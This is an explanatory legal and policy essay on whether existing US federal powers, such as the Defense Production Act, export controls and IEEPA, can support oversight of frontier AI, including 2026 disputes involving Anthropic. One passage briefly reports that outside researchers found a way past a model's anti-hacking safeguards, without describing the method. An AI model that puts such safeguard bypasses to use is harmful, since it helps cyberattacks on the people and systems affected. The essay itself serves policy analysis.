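# Are existing US federal powers enough to oversee frontier AI?

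## The claim and the legal background

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Congress has passed no general law for licensing their training or release. Any federal control over them comes mostly from older statutes that Congress wrote to steer wartime production, restrict exports, respond to foreign emergencies, govern federal purchasing or protect consumers. Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about how much oversight those statutes can support.

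Part of the disagreement is over what is being claimed. The strong claim is that agencies could use existing powers to oversee frontier AI adequately now, if they chose to. The weak claim is that existing powers can provide some oversight until Congress acts. Any given power also raises three questions, whose answers can differ sharply: whether an agency can use it on an AI company at all, whether that use would survive a lawsuit, and whether the result would be adequate oversight. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the June 2026 export-control order to Anthropic and the "voluntary" review framework under Executive Order 14409 together amount to a licensing regime "without any explicit statutory authority from Congress". On that account, the government is already using a power whose legal basis is doubtful.

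### The LawAI memorandum

The best-known survey of these powers comes from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, and readers often credit its authors with the strong claim. They make the weak one. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, start from a yardstick they call AI Oversight. It is a comprehensive regime under which the government could:

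- track and license the hardware for making frontier AI systems;
- track and license the creation of those systems;
- license their dissemination, which the authors call "proliferation".

Their short answer to whether existing authorities can deliver such a regime is "no", partly on principle. They write that the executive should almost never create a licensing programme for a transformative technology "by executive fiat without any congressional input". The rest of the memorandum examines which pieces of the regime the government could assemble in the meantime.

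They err on the side of listing too many powers, and they warn that some are unlikely to be used, would help only indirectly or "would likely face serious legal challenges". They rank the powers by relevance and estimate in words how likely the government is to use each one. They do not estimate how any power would fare in court, because that would depend too heavily on the details, so listing a power does not mean they expect a judge to uphold it.

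The abstract singles out five authorities as particularly promising. The estimates below date from July 2024.

| Power | What it could reach | Likelihood of use for AI Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law for steering industry toward national defence | Tracking and licensing of hardware and creation; licensing of release | Information-gathering already in use, further use reasonably likely; priority orders and subsidies reasonably likely |
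| Export Administration Regulations, the rules on exporting items with civilian and military uses | Tracking and licensing of hardware and creation; licensing of release | Already in use; likely to see further use |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which covers transactions with a foreign element in a declared emergency | Tracking and licensing of hardware and creation; licensing of release | Already in use; may see further use |
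| Conditions on federal contracts and perhaps grants | Tracking and licensing of hardware and creation; licensing of release | Reasonably likely |
| Consumer protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Tracking and licensing of creation; licensing of release | Unlikely for licensing; possible for tracking |

The table's "already in use" entries for the DPA and IEEPA referred to Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. The right-hand column measures the chance that a power will be used in some way, which is a lower bar than its use for licensing. For example, the table calls priority orders under the DPA "reasonably likely", but the paper's discussion of the statute describes a licensing scheme on that basis as unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely to occur.

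The later parts of *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* cover low-ranked powers, most of which were designed for other purposes. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President seize or close certain electronic devices in an emergency. It might cover data centres, but it applies only to devices suitable for use as navigational aids, and no President has ever invoked it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign stakes in American companies, so its powers don't extend to a lab with only American investors. The Atomic Energy Act bars disclosure of nuclear weapons data, which a capable enough model might infer from public sources. A permit scheme based on the Act would invite free-speech challenges, and the government would struggle to show in advance that a developer had "reason to believe" its model would be used against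 the country. Copyright suits could in theory bring damages above $15 billion and briefly halt large training runs, though Congress would be unlikely to let the halt last. Antitrust law is mainly an obstacle, since labs that fear enforcement will not agree on shared safety standards or a joint pause. The laws against biological and chemical weapons apply to people who *knowingly* help to make them, and there is no precedent for using these laws to stop the release of a general-purpose tool. The Federal Select Agent Program governs dangerous pathogens, and courts would probably hold that a licensing scheme based on it alone exceeded the health department's authority.

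### A parallel study of everyday harms

In June 2024, a month before the LawAI memorandum, the Center for American Progress (CAP), a Washington think tank, and Governing for Impact, a regulatory policy group, published their own survey, *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues go agency by agency through the White House and its budget office, the Departments of Labor and Education, the housing regulators and nine financial bodies, and make more than 80 recommendations. They did this partly because the government had not. In 2020 the White House told agencies to list the statutes under which they could regulate AI, and only the health department seems to have answered in detail.

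The study considers a wider range of harms than LawAI does, mostly those that arise when someone uses an AI system in lending, tenant screening, hiring or monitoring workers. Klarman and Conner (2024) give examples from the study in *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law*. The budget office could require federal contractors, who employ roughly a fifth of American workers, to test automated employment systems before using them. Financial regulators could designate the largest cloud companies as systemically important under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 banking law, which would bring them under Federal Reserve supervision. That proposal would reach firms that supply computing power for frontier models, but its purpose is to keep the financial system stable.

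The study leaves out the FTC and the Commerce Department's export controls, so it overlaps with the LawAI memorandum mainly on contracts and emergency powers. It also supports the weak form of the claim. Klarman, who runs Governing for Impact, and Conner, CAP's head of technology policy, write that there is "little doubt" the actions are insufficient on their own. Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues say they did not analyse the litigation risk of each proposal, a step they call necessary before anyone acts on it. Both 2024 surveys therefore describe actions agencies might try without settling which ones courts would allow.

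### From statute to order to lawsuit

A federal agency has no general power to act for the public good. Congress grants particular powers by statute, usually for a stated purpose and with conditions. If Congress grants a power to the President, the President can issue an executive order that tells agencies how to use it. An executive order can direct the use of powers that come from a statute or the Constitution, but it cannot create new ones. The agency acts by issuing either a rule that binds a whole class of companies or an order or letter to one company.

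To issue a rule, an agency must normally publish a proposal, let the public comment, respond to the comments, publish a final version and wait another 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, another LawAI paper, reaching the final version can take several months to several years, and White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. Agencies can skip steps for "good cause". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, waived the usual 30-day wait when it tightened its chip rules in October 2023.

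A company harmed by an agency's action can usually sue. The court then decides whether the statute authorises the action and whether the action violates the Constitution. Much depends on who decides what an unclear phrase in the statute means. *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock, 2024) illustrates this with a dispute over electric motors. A statute let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and the department applied them to motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers objected that anything above one horsepower was not small. The court found the phrase ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, which was enough for the department to win under a 1984 precedent called *Chevron*.

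In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute best means, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them. The change matters for AI because the relevant statutes are old. The FTC's ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices, for example, dates from 1938, and the agency can no longer resolve on its own authority the ambiguities that arise when it applies those words to AI.

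### The objection that Congress must act

The major questions doctrine also limits agencies' power. *The Supreme Court's "Major Questions" Doctrine* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) explains that Congress often delegates power in general terms, but that these may not be enough when an agency tries to decide an issue of major national significance. The agency then needs clear authorisation. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had a statute that required it to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The agency read those words to cover shifting the whole grid from coal to cleaner sources. The Court held that so large a policy needed a clearer mandate.

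Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply both rules to two possible AI policies, requiring government approval before a developer trains or releases a dangerous model and classifying sensitive AI research as secret. They see "no doubt" that an approval regime would raise a major question, given that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 alone, and they find no statute that authorizes one clearly enough. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which wrote AI standards under Executive Order 14110, can set voluntary standards but cannot enforce them. The DPA exists to secure supplies for defence, so using it to hold back a product would reverse its purpose. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are also not a scarce material that the government could ration, since anyone who has them can copy them. The aviation and drug regulators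 can deal with AI in aircraft or medical devices, but no agency has power over frontier models as such. The paper therefore concludes that "Congress must act."

Mark and Scher do not think a statute would end the difficulties. In their view, the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An approval scheme could survive a First Amendment challenge if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, but secrecy orders for research would have to meet the much stricter test that courts apply to censorship before publication. Ordinary procedure would also be too slow. Clearing a new set of questions to companies under federal paperwork rules alone can take 208 days, and they want Congress to exempt AI regulators from those rules.

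### How far the objection reaches

This argument is hard to answer as a case against the strong form of the claim, and LawAI had already reached much the same conclusion. It is less effective against the weak form. Mark and Scher test the most ambitious policies available, but they allow that the DPA's provision for compulsory information collection might let the government make computing providers report large training runs. They object that reporting "would not necessarily restrict model release", which is true but only bears on whether reporting would be adequate. Requiring a few companies to file reports is also a much smaller step than restructuring the power grid, so a court has less reason to call it a major question.

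*Loper Bright* also has limits, and *After Chevron* (Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin, 2024) cautions against overstating it. Justice Elena Kagan warned in dissent that courts would now "play a commanding role" in deciding which rules constrain AI. LawAI's paper on defining frontier models argues that this is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the ruling does not affect statutes that expressly give an agency discretion. If Congress has told an official to take whatever steps the official judges necessary, a court decides only whether the step falls within that grant. Some of the national-security statutes on LawAI's list contain such language, but the FTC's statute is much vaguer and so more open to challenge under *Loper Bright*.

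The best reply is that most of the powers LawAI ranks highest involve national security or foreign trade, where it is unsettled whether the major questions doctrine applies with full force. The main authority is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), in which six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that IEEPA, which lets the President "regulate" imports in an emergency, does not authorise tariffs. Only three of them, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the doctrine. Roberts refused to exempt emergency statutes from it. He also refused to exempt foreign affairs, but his reason was specific to tariffs, since the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress alone. He did not decide how the doctrine applies to "other powers that implicate foreign affairs". Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation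 and saw no need for the doctrine. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the three dissenters, would not apply it to foreign affairs at all, reasoning that Congress deliberately writes such statutes broadly.

The ruling thus produced no majority on whether the major questions doctrine applies to national-security statutes, and Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, calls the doctrine's future far from settled. For AI, the details of the ruling favour some powers over others. The opinion of the Court accepts that IEEPA plainly allows the President to block imports and prohibit transactions, and Roberts counted it against the tariffs that no President had used the statute to impose them in half a century. Limiting a foreign buyer's access to a model looks fairly close to established practice, but requiring a licence to release a model to Americans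 does not, and it would be difficult to present as foreign affairs. The government could also lose a case where the doctrine does not apply, since Kagan rejected the tariffs on the plain words of the statute.

Lower courts add further uncertainty. Before the tariff ruling, Schmoyer (2024) compared decisions in two federal appeals circuits since *West Virginia*. Courts in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had found that eight agency actions triggered the doctrine, while courts in the Ninth, which includes California, had found one. The two circuits also split on whether the doctrine applies to the President's power over federal purchasing, which a President would use to require AI safety conditions in federal contracts. Whether such a condition survives a legal challenge could therefore depend on where a company sues.

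## The Defense Production Act: reporting, priority orders and voluntary agreements

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) during the Korean War so that the government could make private industry supply what the war required. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the original Act also let the President requisition property, fix prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control consumer credit. Congress let those powers expire in 1953, and the ones that remain fall under Titles I, III and VII. Congress has since widened the Act's definition of "national defense", which now covers energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". This breadth is why people who want to oversee AI without new legislation so often turn to the Act.

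### Compulsory reporting under section 705

Section 705, part of Title VII, is the only power in the Act that the government has used to oversee AI developers. It lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require that person to keep records, inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to administering the Act, which includes studying whether American industry can support the national defence. The President delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS normally uses it to survey one industry at a time. In November 2026, for example, Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement that BIS was surveying about 500 manufacturing entities on what limits 3D printing in defence production.

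Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, put the same power to a new use. It told Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. These companies had to tell the government about:

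- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected them from attack;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, and what the company had done in response.

The order required anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. It also required companies to hand over test results, but it did not require a model to pass any test.

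On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. Within three days, Commerce announced on social media that companies had to report "vital information", especially safety test results. Bullock and colleagues noted in July 2024 that Commerce had still not published a rule or notice describing what it was asking for.

That changed on 11 September 2024, when BIS proposed a standing rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, by the law firm Akin Gump, gives the rule's two thresholds. Developers would have to report any training run of more than 10^26 computational operations. Owners would have to report any computing cluster whose machines were networked at 300 gigabits per second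 or faster and could together perform at least 10^20 operations per second.

A cluster at that second threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the first in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs fall short of the maximum, and at 40% of it the same run would take 29 days. A developer could start and finish either run between quarterly reports, so if the rule had covered only past activity, BIS would often have learned about a model after its training had ended. The proposal addressed this by also requiring companies to report their plans for the following six months.

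A company with something to report would notify BIS, receive detailed questions and have 30 days to answer them. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new. BIS promised to treat the answers as confidential. According to Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*, the duty would have applied to US citizens, green-card holders and companies, and to anyone else located in the United States. The proposal did not mention subsidiaries, so it was unclear whether a training run by a company's overseas subsidiary would count.

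Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, and President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. BIS never finalised the rule but seems not to have formally withdrawn it either, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still lists it as a proposal. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports but did not change section 705, so a later President could demand the same reports without new legislation.

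### Objections to the reporting rule

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry groups said from the start that the order misused the Act. Nobody had sued by July 2024, and the revocation later left nothing to challenge, so no court has considered their objections.

A reporting duty restricts nothing, so the objection that the DPA is about production and not restriction fits it poorly. Bullock and colleagues also call the objection legally dubious. BIS tied each kind of information to supply. It said it needed to know how many companies were building these models in case the government had to stimulate development, how reliable the models were because defence contractors would put them into equipment, and how secure they were because an enemy might disable them. The connection is weakest for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because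 the results are mainly evidence of a threat and only indirectly evidence of what American industry can produce. BIS justified asking for them on the ground that the government might have to invest in countermeasures.

Critics also said that AI presented no national emergency. LawAI finds this objection equally dubious, and the statute supports that view. Section 705 does not mention an emergency, and much of what Congress now counts as national defence happens in peacetime.

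The objection that past surveys were one-off is stronger, and LawAI largely agrees with it. Earlier BIS surveys each covered an industry at a single moment, and the last one on AI dated from 1994. Executive Order 14110 required reports on an "ongoing basis" with no end date. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected even to the ordinary peacetime surveys, which he said would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. His remark does not bind a court, but Chief Justice Roberts counted the novelty of the emergency tariffs against them in 2026, and a judge could apply the same reasoning to permanent reporting. The government's best answer would be the Act's phrase "in his discretion", the kind of express grant that *Loper Bright* leaves intact.

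### From reporting to vetting

A duty to report is less demanding than a duty to let the government examine a model before release. In spring 2026 the Trump administration was considering a "review system" that would give it "first access" to models with strong hacking abilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, concluded that the President probably could not make such a review compulsory. They thought the DPA was the most plausible legal basis, but still an unlikely one. On their reading, Title I concerns contracts, Title III concerns financial incentives, and Title VII is a "potpourri" of provisions for administering the rest. The government may use its information power to question companies and inspect their records and property to find weak points in defence supply chains. They write that compelled disclosure of a model does not fit neatly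 into any of these provisions.

Section 705 may allow slightly more than that, because it covers inspection of "property", and a government lawyer could argue that testing a model counts as inspecting it. Even if a court agreed, section 705 would not let BIS delay a release during the inspection or forbid one after a bad result.

Ball and Frazier propose a voluntary arrangement instead. Developers would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within Commerce, examine a model for two or three weeks before general release. If the center found serious hacking ability, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose director could then determine that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently. That determination would open a federal response fund to help governments and businesses prepare. Ball and Frazier expect developers to cooperate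 to avoid both blame for a cyberattack and a compulsory regime. The second incentive is rather weak by their own argument, because they think a compulsory regime would probably be unlawful without a new statute.

### Priority orders and the allocation of chips

Title I lets the government tell companies whom to serve first. An agency gives its contract a rating, and the supplier must fill rated orders before all others. Six agencies hold this power, under regulations that BIS administers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, calls this power the Act's "workhorse", which agencies use regularly for defence purchases, including software. A priority order to a frontier developer would get the government faster access to the model that other customers already use. Others have suggested using priority orders to secure cloud computing in a crisis,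 or to move government chip orders ahead of private ones. Such orders would do little to control what a developer trains or releases.

The same title gives the President a much broader power to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the President thinks necessary for the national defence. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the President must find that it is scarce and critical, and that meeting defence needs any other way would seriously disrupt the market. During the Korean War the government used this power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories.

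LawAI's memorandum describes how the government could turn allocation into a partial licensing scheme. BIS would write safety requirements for developers and allocate the limited supply of advanced chips to those that met them. Alternatively, it could order developers that fell short to put other work ahead of training dangerous models. Frontier training requires many chips, so controlling who gets them would give the government considerable control over training. Chips also meet the scarcity condition better than model weights do.

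Bullock and colleagues call this unprecedentedly aggressive compared with past uses of Title I. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies issued priority orders to get masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies made sooner, whereas the chip scheme would hold some production back. By their account, no government has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. Rozenshtein disagrees, counting pandemic orders that redirected medical supplies and test kits to domestic use, but he too describes the power as largely untested. In the scheme's favour, official guidance says that Title I powers can protect the country against terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters, all of which worry people who study the risks of frontier AI.

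The scheme would probably be harder to defend in court than the reporting rule. It would rely on general words about allocating materials to let BIS decide which companies may build frontier models, which would invite a major questions challenge. It would also miss developers that already owned enough chips, because they would not need a new allocation, although the government might try to reach their data centres by relying on the word "facilities".

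### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The most serious attempt to use Title I on a frontier developer aimed instead to remove the company's restrictions on its model. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed in a strategy memorandum that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions. On 24 February Hegseth met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

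Rozenshtein, a law professor writing the day after the meeting, argues that the answer depends on whether the government is demanding an existing product or a new one. The statute lets the President require companies to accept contracts, but it does not say whether this includes contracts for things they do not make. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security believe it does. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, replies that Congress would have needed to say so clearly. The regulations tend to support Baker, because by default a company may reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", although Commerce can direct otherwise.

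If the Pentagon wanted only the contractual restrictions removed, it could argue that the product would stay the same, with the same weights and abilities, and that the allocation power lets the President set conditions of supply. Anthropic could argue that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favours the government.

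An order to retrain Claude without its safety training would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compares such an order with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts. The government would have a stronger case under the DPA, which expressly authorises compulsion, than the FBI had under a general statute about court orders. But forced retraining would also raise a free-speech question, because courts have not settled whether a developer's choices about how its model behaves are a form of expression.

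A company that received such an order would probably comply under protest, because refusal carries criminal penalties, and ask a court to suspend the order within days. Rozenshtein adds that Hegseth could succeed without winning such a case if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. The Pentagon later used procurement law to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) mentions no Title I order to an AI company in its survey of recent uses of the Defense Production Act.

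The episode is a reason for caution about relying on Title I for oversight. The power is strongest when the government wants a company to provide more and do it sooner, and a President can use it against a developer's safety restrictions at least as easily as in support of them.

### Voluntary agreements and subsidies

Section 708 offers a way round the antitrust fears that keep developers from agreeing on safety standards or a joint pause. The President must first find that there may be a "direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". The government can then consult companies and approve a voluntary agreement between them. Participants have a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases for anything they did to carry out the agreement. LawAI suggests that developers could use this protection to share information about dangerous capabilities, do joint safety research,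 adopt common standards, or agree to pause or pace the growth of their training runs. The Jerusalem Post reported that President Trump made a finding in the statute's words in a memorandum on 11 June 2026, but the memorandum concerned munitions and supply chains.

Section 708 probably carries the least legal risk of the Act's powers, because developers choose whether to join an agreement. That is also its main weakness as oversight. It can protect developers who already want to pause, but it cannot make a reluctant developer join, and a single large holdout might lead the others to leave. An agreement also needs the President's approval, which an administration that wanted faster development could withhold.

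Title III lets the government pay for productive capacity through subsidies, loans and purchase commitments. In October 2026 the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, which is typical of recent Title III spending (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). In 2023 President Biden authorised spending on printed circuit boards and advanced chip packaging. The government could attach conditions to such money, such as requiring a chip maker to track who buys its products. But the conditions would bind only companies that took the money, and the sums are small by the AI industry's standards. The Congressional Research Service reports that the law caps the uncommitted balance of the Act's fund at $750 million a year. The Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion for the Act in the 2027 budget, mostly for chemicals,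 minerals, munitions and similar needs.

### Whether the Act is still in force

Most of the Act is temporary, and Congress has recently renewed it for only a few months at a time. The last long renewal ran out on 30 September 2025, and the powers lapsed until November. A law passed that month extended them to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and the annual defence bill then extended them to 30 September 2026. The next stopgap budget law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the date to 11 December 2026. It took effect when the President signed it on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. These powers are therefore still in force in early December 2026 but will lapse within days unless Congress extends them again.

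If the Act lapses, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones, but companies must still perform the rated contracts they already have, as the law firm Haynes Boone explains in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Section 705 would also lapse, removing the legal basis for a quarterly reporting regime for AI developers. Section 708 would remain in force because it is one of the few provisions with no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The government's power to approve voluntary agreements is therefore more secure than its power to compel companies.

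A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the temporary powers to September 2031 but narrow Title I. The President can now use Title I whenever he judges it necessary for the national defence, but the bill would restrict its use to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, though it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August. An amendment to the annual defence bill, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would limit any control over the civilian distribution of a material to one year, with a possible extension of up to 180 days. If Congress adopted both limits, a President would have to declare an emergency before allocating chips to developers that met safety conditions, and the scheme would expire within about eighteen months.

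## Export controls and emergency economic powers

Unlike the Defense Production Act, export controls are designed to restrict transfers, so they suit a government that wants to restrict a dangerous model, but only where a foreign country or foreign person is involved. The Commerce Department's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises that authority through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses.

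### How the regulations work

The Commerce Control List names more than 3,000 items, according to Bullock and colleagues. Exporters need a licence from BIS to send a listed item to some or all countries, and advanced AI chips need one for China. In 2024 the list contained very little AI software, apart from a narrow category of programs for training neural networks to analyse geospatial imagery. When a list is precise, companies can easily design products that fall just outside it. After BIS restricted Nvidia's best chips in October 2022, the company sold modified versions to China until BIS restricted those too a year later.

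Other controls depend on who will receive an item or what they will do with it. The Entity List names companies and people who can receive items only under licence. "Catch-all" rules require a licence even for unlisted items if the exporter knows they will help make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or serve certain military purposes. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* reports that BIS applied this logic to AI in May 2025, announcing that supplying chips can require a licence if the supplier knows that a model will serve weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence.

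The regulations also require "US persons", including companies, to get a licence before they "support" weapons programmes or the military intelligence services of certain countries. Support includes any service they know may assist those programmes or agencies. Because the rule applies to conduct, it could cover a developer that helps a foreign military without sending it any controlled item.

"Export" also has a wide meaning. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague who is a foreign national, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign for this purpose.

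BIS can impose many of these requirements on one company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, without public comment. It sent one to Nvidia in August 2022 about chip sales to China and Russia. Such letters are fairly common in the chip trade and often come before a public rule, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains.

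### Open-weight models and the First Amendment

The EAR generally do not apply to software that its owner has "published", meaning made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. BIS therefore has little power over later copies of a model's weights once the developer has posted them for anyone to download. BIS's first control on weights, written in January 2025, covered only certain closed-weight models.

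The harder case is a developer that has not yet published. Posting non-public data to the internet can be an export, so BIS could try to require a licence before the first release. Courts might treat that requirement as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before anyone has heard it, which they rarely allow.

In the 1990s the government required licences to publish encryption software, and courts found that this violated the First Amendment. In the best-known case, *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled in 1999 for a mathematician who wanted to publish his source code. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the panel's reasoning is not binding. The panel had also limited its reasoning to source code, which programmers read and use to exchange ideas.

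Bullock and colleagues suggest that model weights are easier to restrict than source code because weights are "purely functional," meaning that they tell a computer what to do and communicate nothing to a human reader. This is a good argument, but a court could still find that researchers who publish weights for others to study and modify are communicating. The law is also unsettled on when computer code counts as speech.

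BIS might avoid the question by using the rule on US persons and arguing that giving some people access to a model is "support" for a prohibited use. That argument would work best against a developer who knew who the users were, which someone who posts weights publicly usually doesn't. The constitutional risk is lowest for closed models, since BIS has long controlled proprietary software without much First Amendment difficulty.

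### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both of which were closed. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relays a Bloomberg report on the letter.

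The letter cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22 lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of ECRA, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

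Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in countries of concern could use Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the order covered every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons, and Mayer Brown calls that breadth unprecedented. Commerce could argue that a hostile intelligence service can easily open an account in a friendly country.

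The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the models were. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that this made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Later evidence favours Anthropic on that last point, though it comes from the company's own tests. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that these tests reproduced the results with less capable models. It also reports that more than 80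 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The government has not published its assessment.

On 26 June a second letter from Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter also exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but it kept the restriction on Fable 5. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls, and Anthropic restored both models the next day.

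In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. In the withdrawal letter, which Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported on for Reuters, the government reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

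### Whether using a model is an export

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal framework at least facially plausible, while Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". The two views are closer than they appear, because the strength of the order's legal basis depends on whether Commerce was controlling the model's weights, its outputs or remote access to it.

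**Weights.** Both agree that weights fit the regulations best. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so sending them abroad looks like an ordinary export of technology. But users of Fable 5 never received its weights, which stayed on Anthropic's servers. A control on weights alone would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the flaw.

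Sources also disagree about whether a control on weights still existed in June 2026. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, had put the weights of certain advanced closed models on the control list as item 4E091. Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded the rule as soon as he returned to office, while the Harvard Law Review essay says that BIS rescinded it in May 2025. Commerce announced the rescission on 13 May 2025 and told officials not to enforce the rule, with a formal notice to follow, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The notice took another eighteen months, and the control remained legally in place until 19 November 2026, when a new BIS rule removed item 4E091.

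The entry for model weights was therefore still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, though BIS had never enforced it. This slightly weakens the essay's point that Commerce could not have relied on the entry because it no longer existed. The entry would not have helped Commerce much anyway, since users had no access to the weights.

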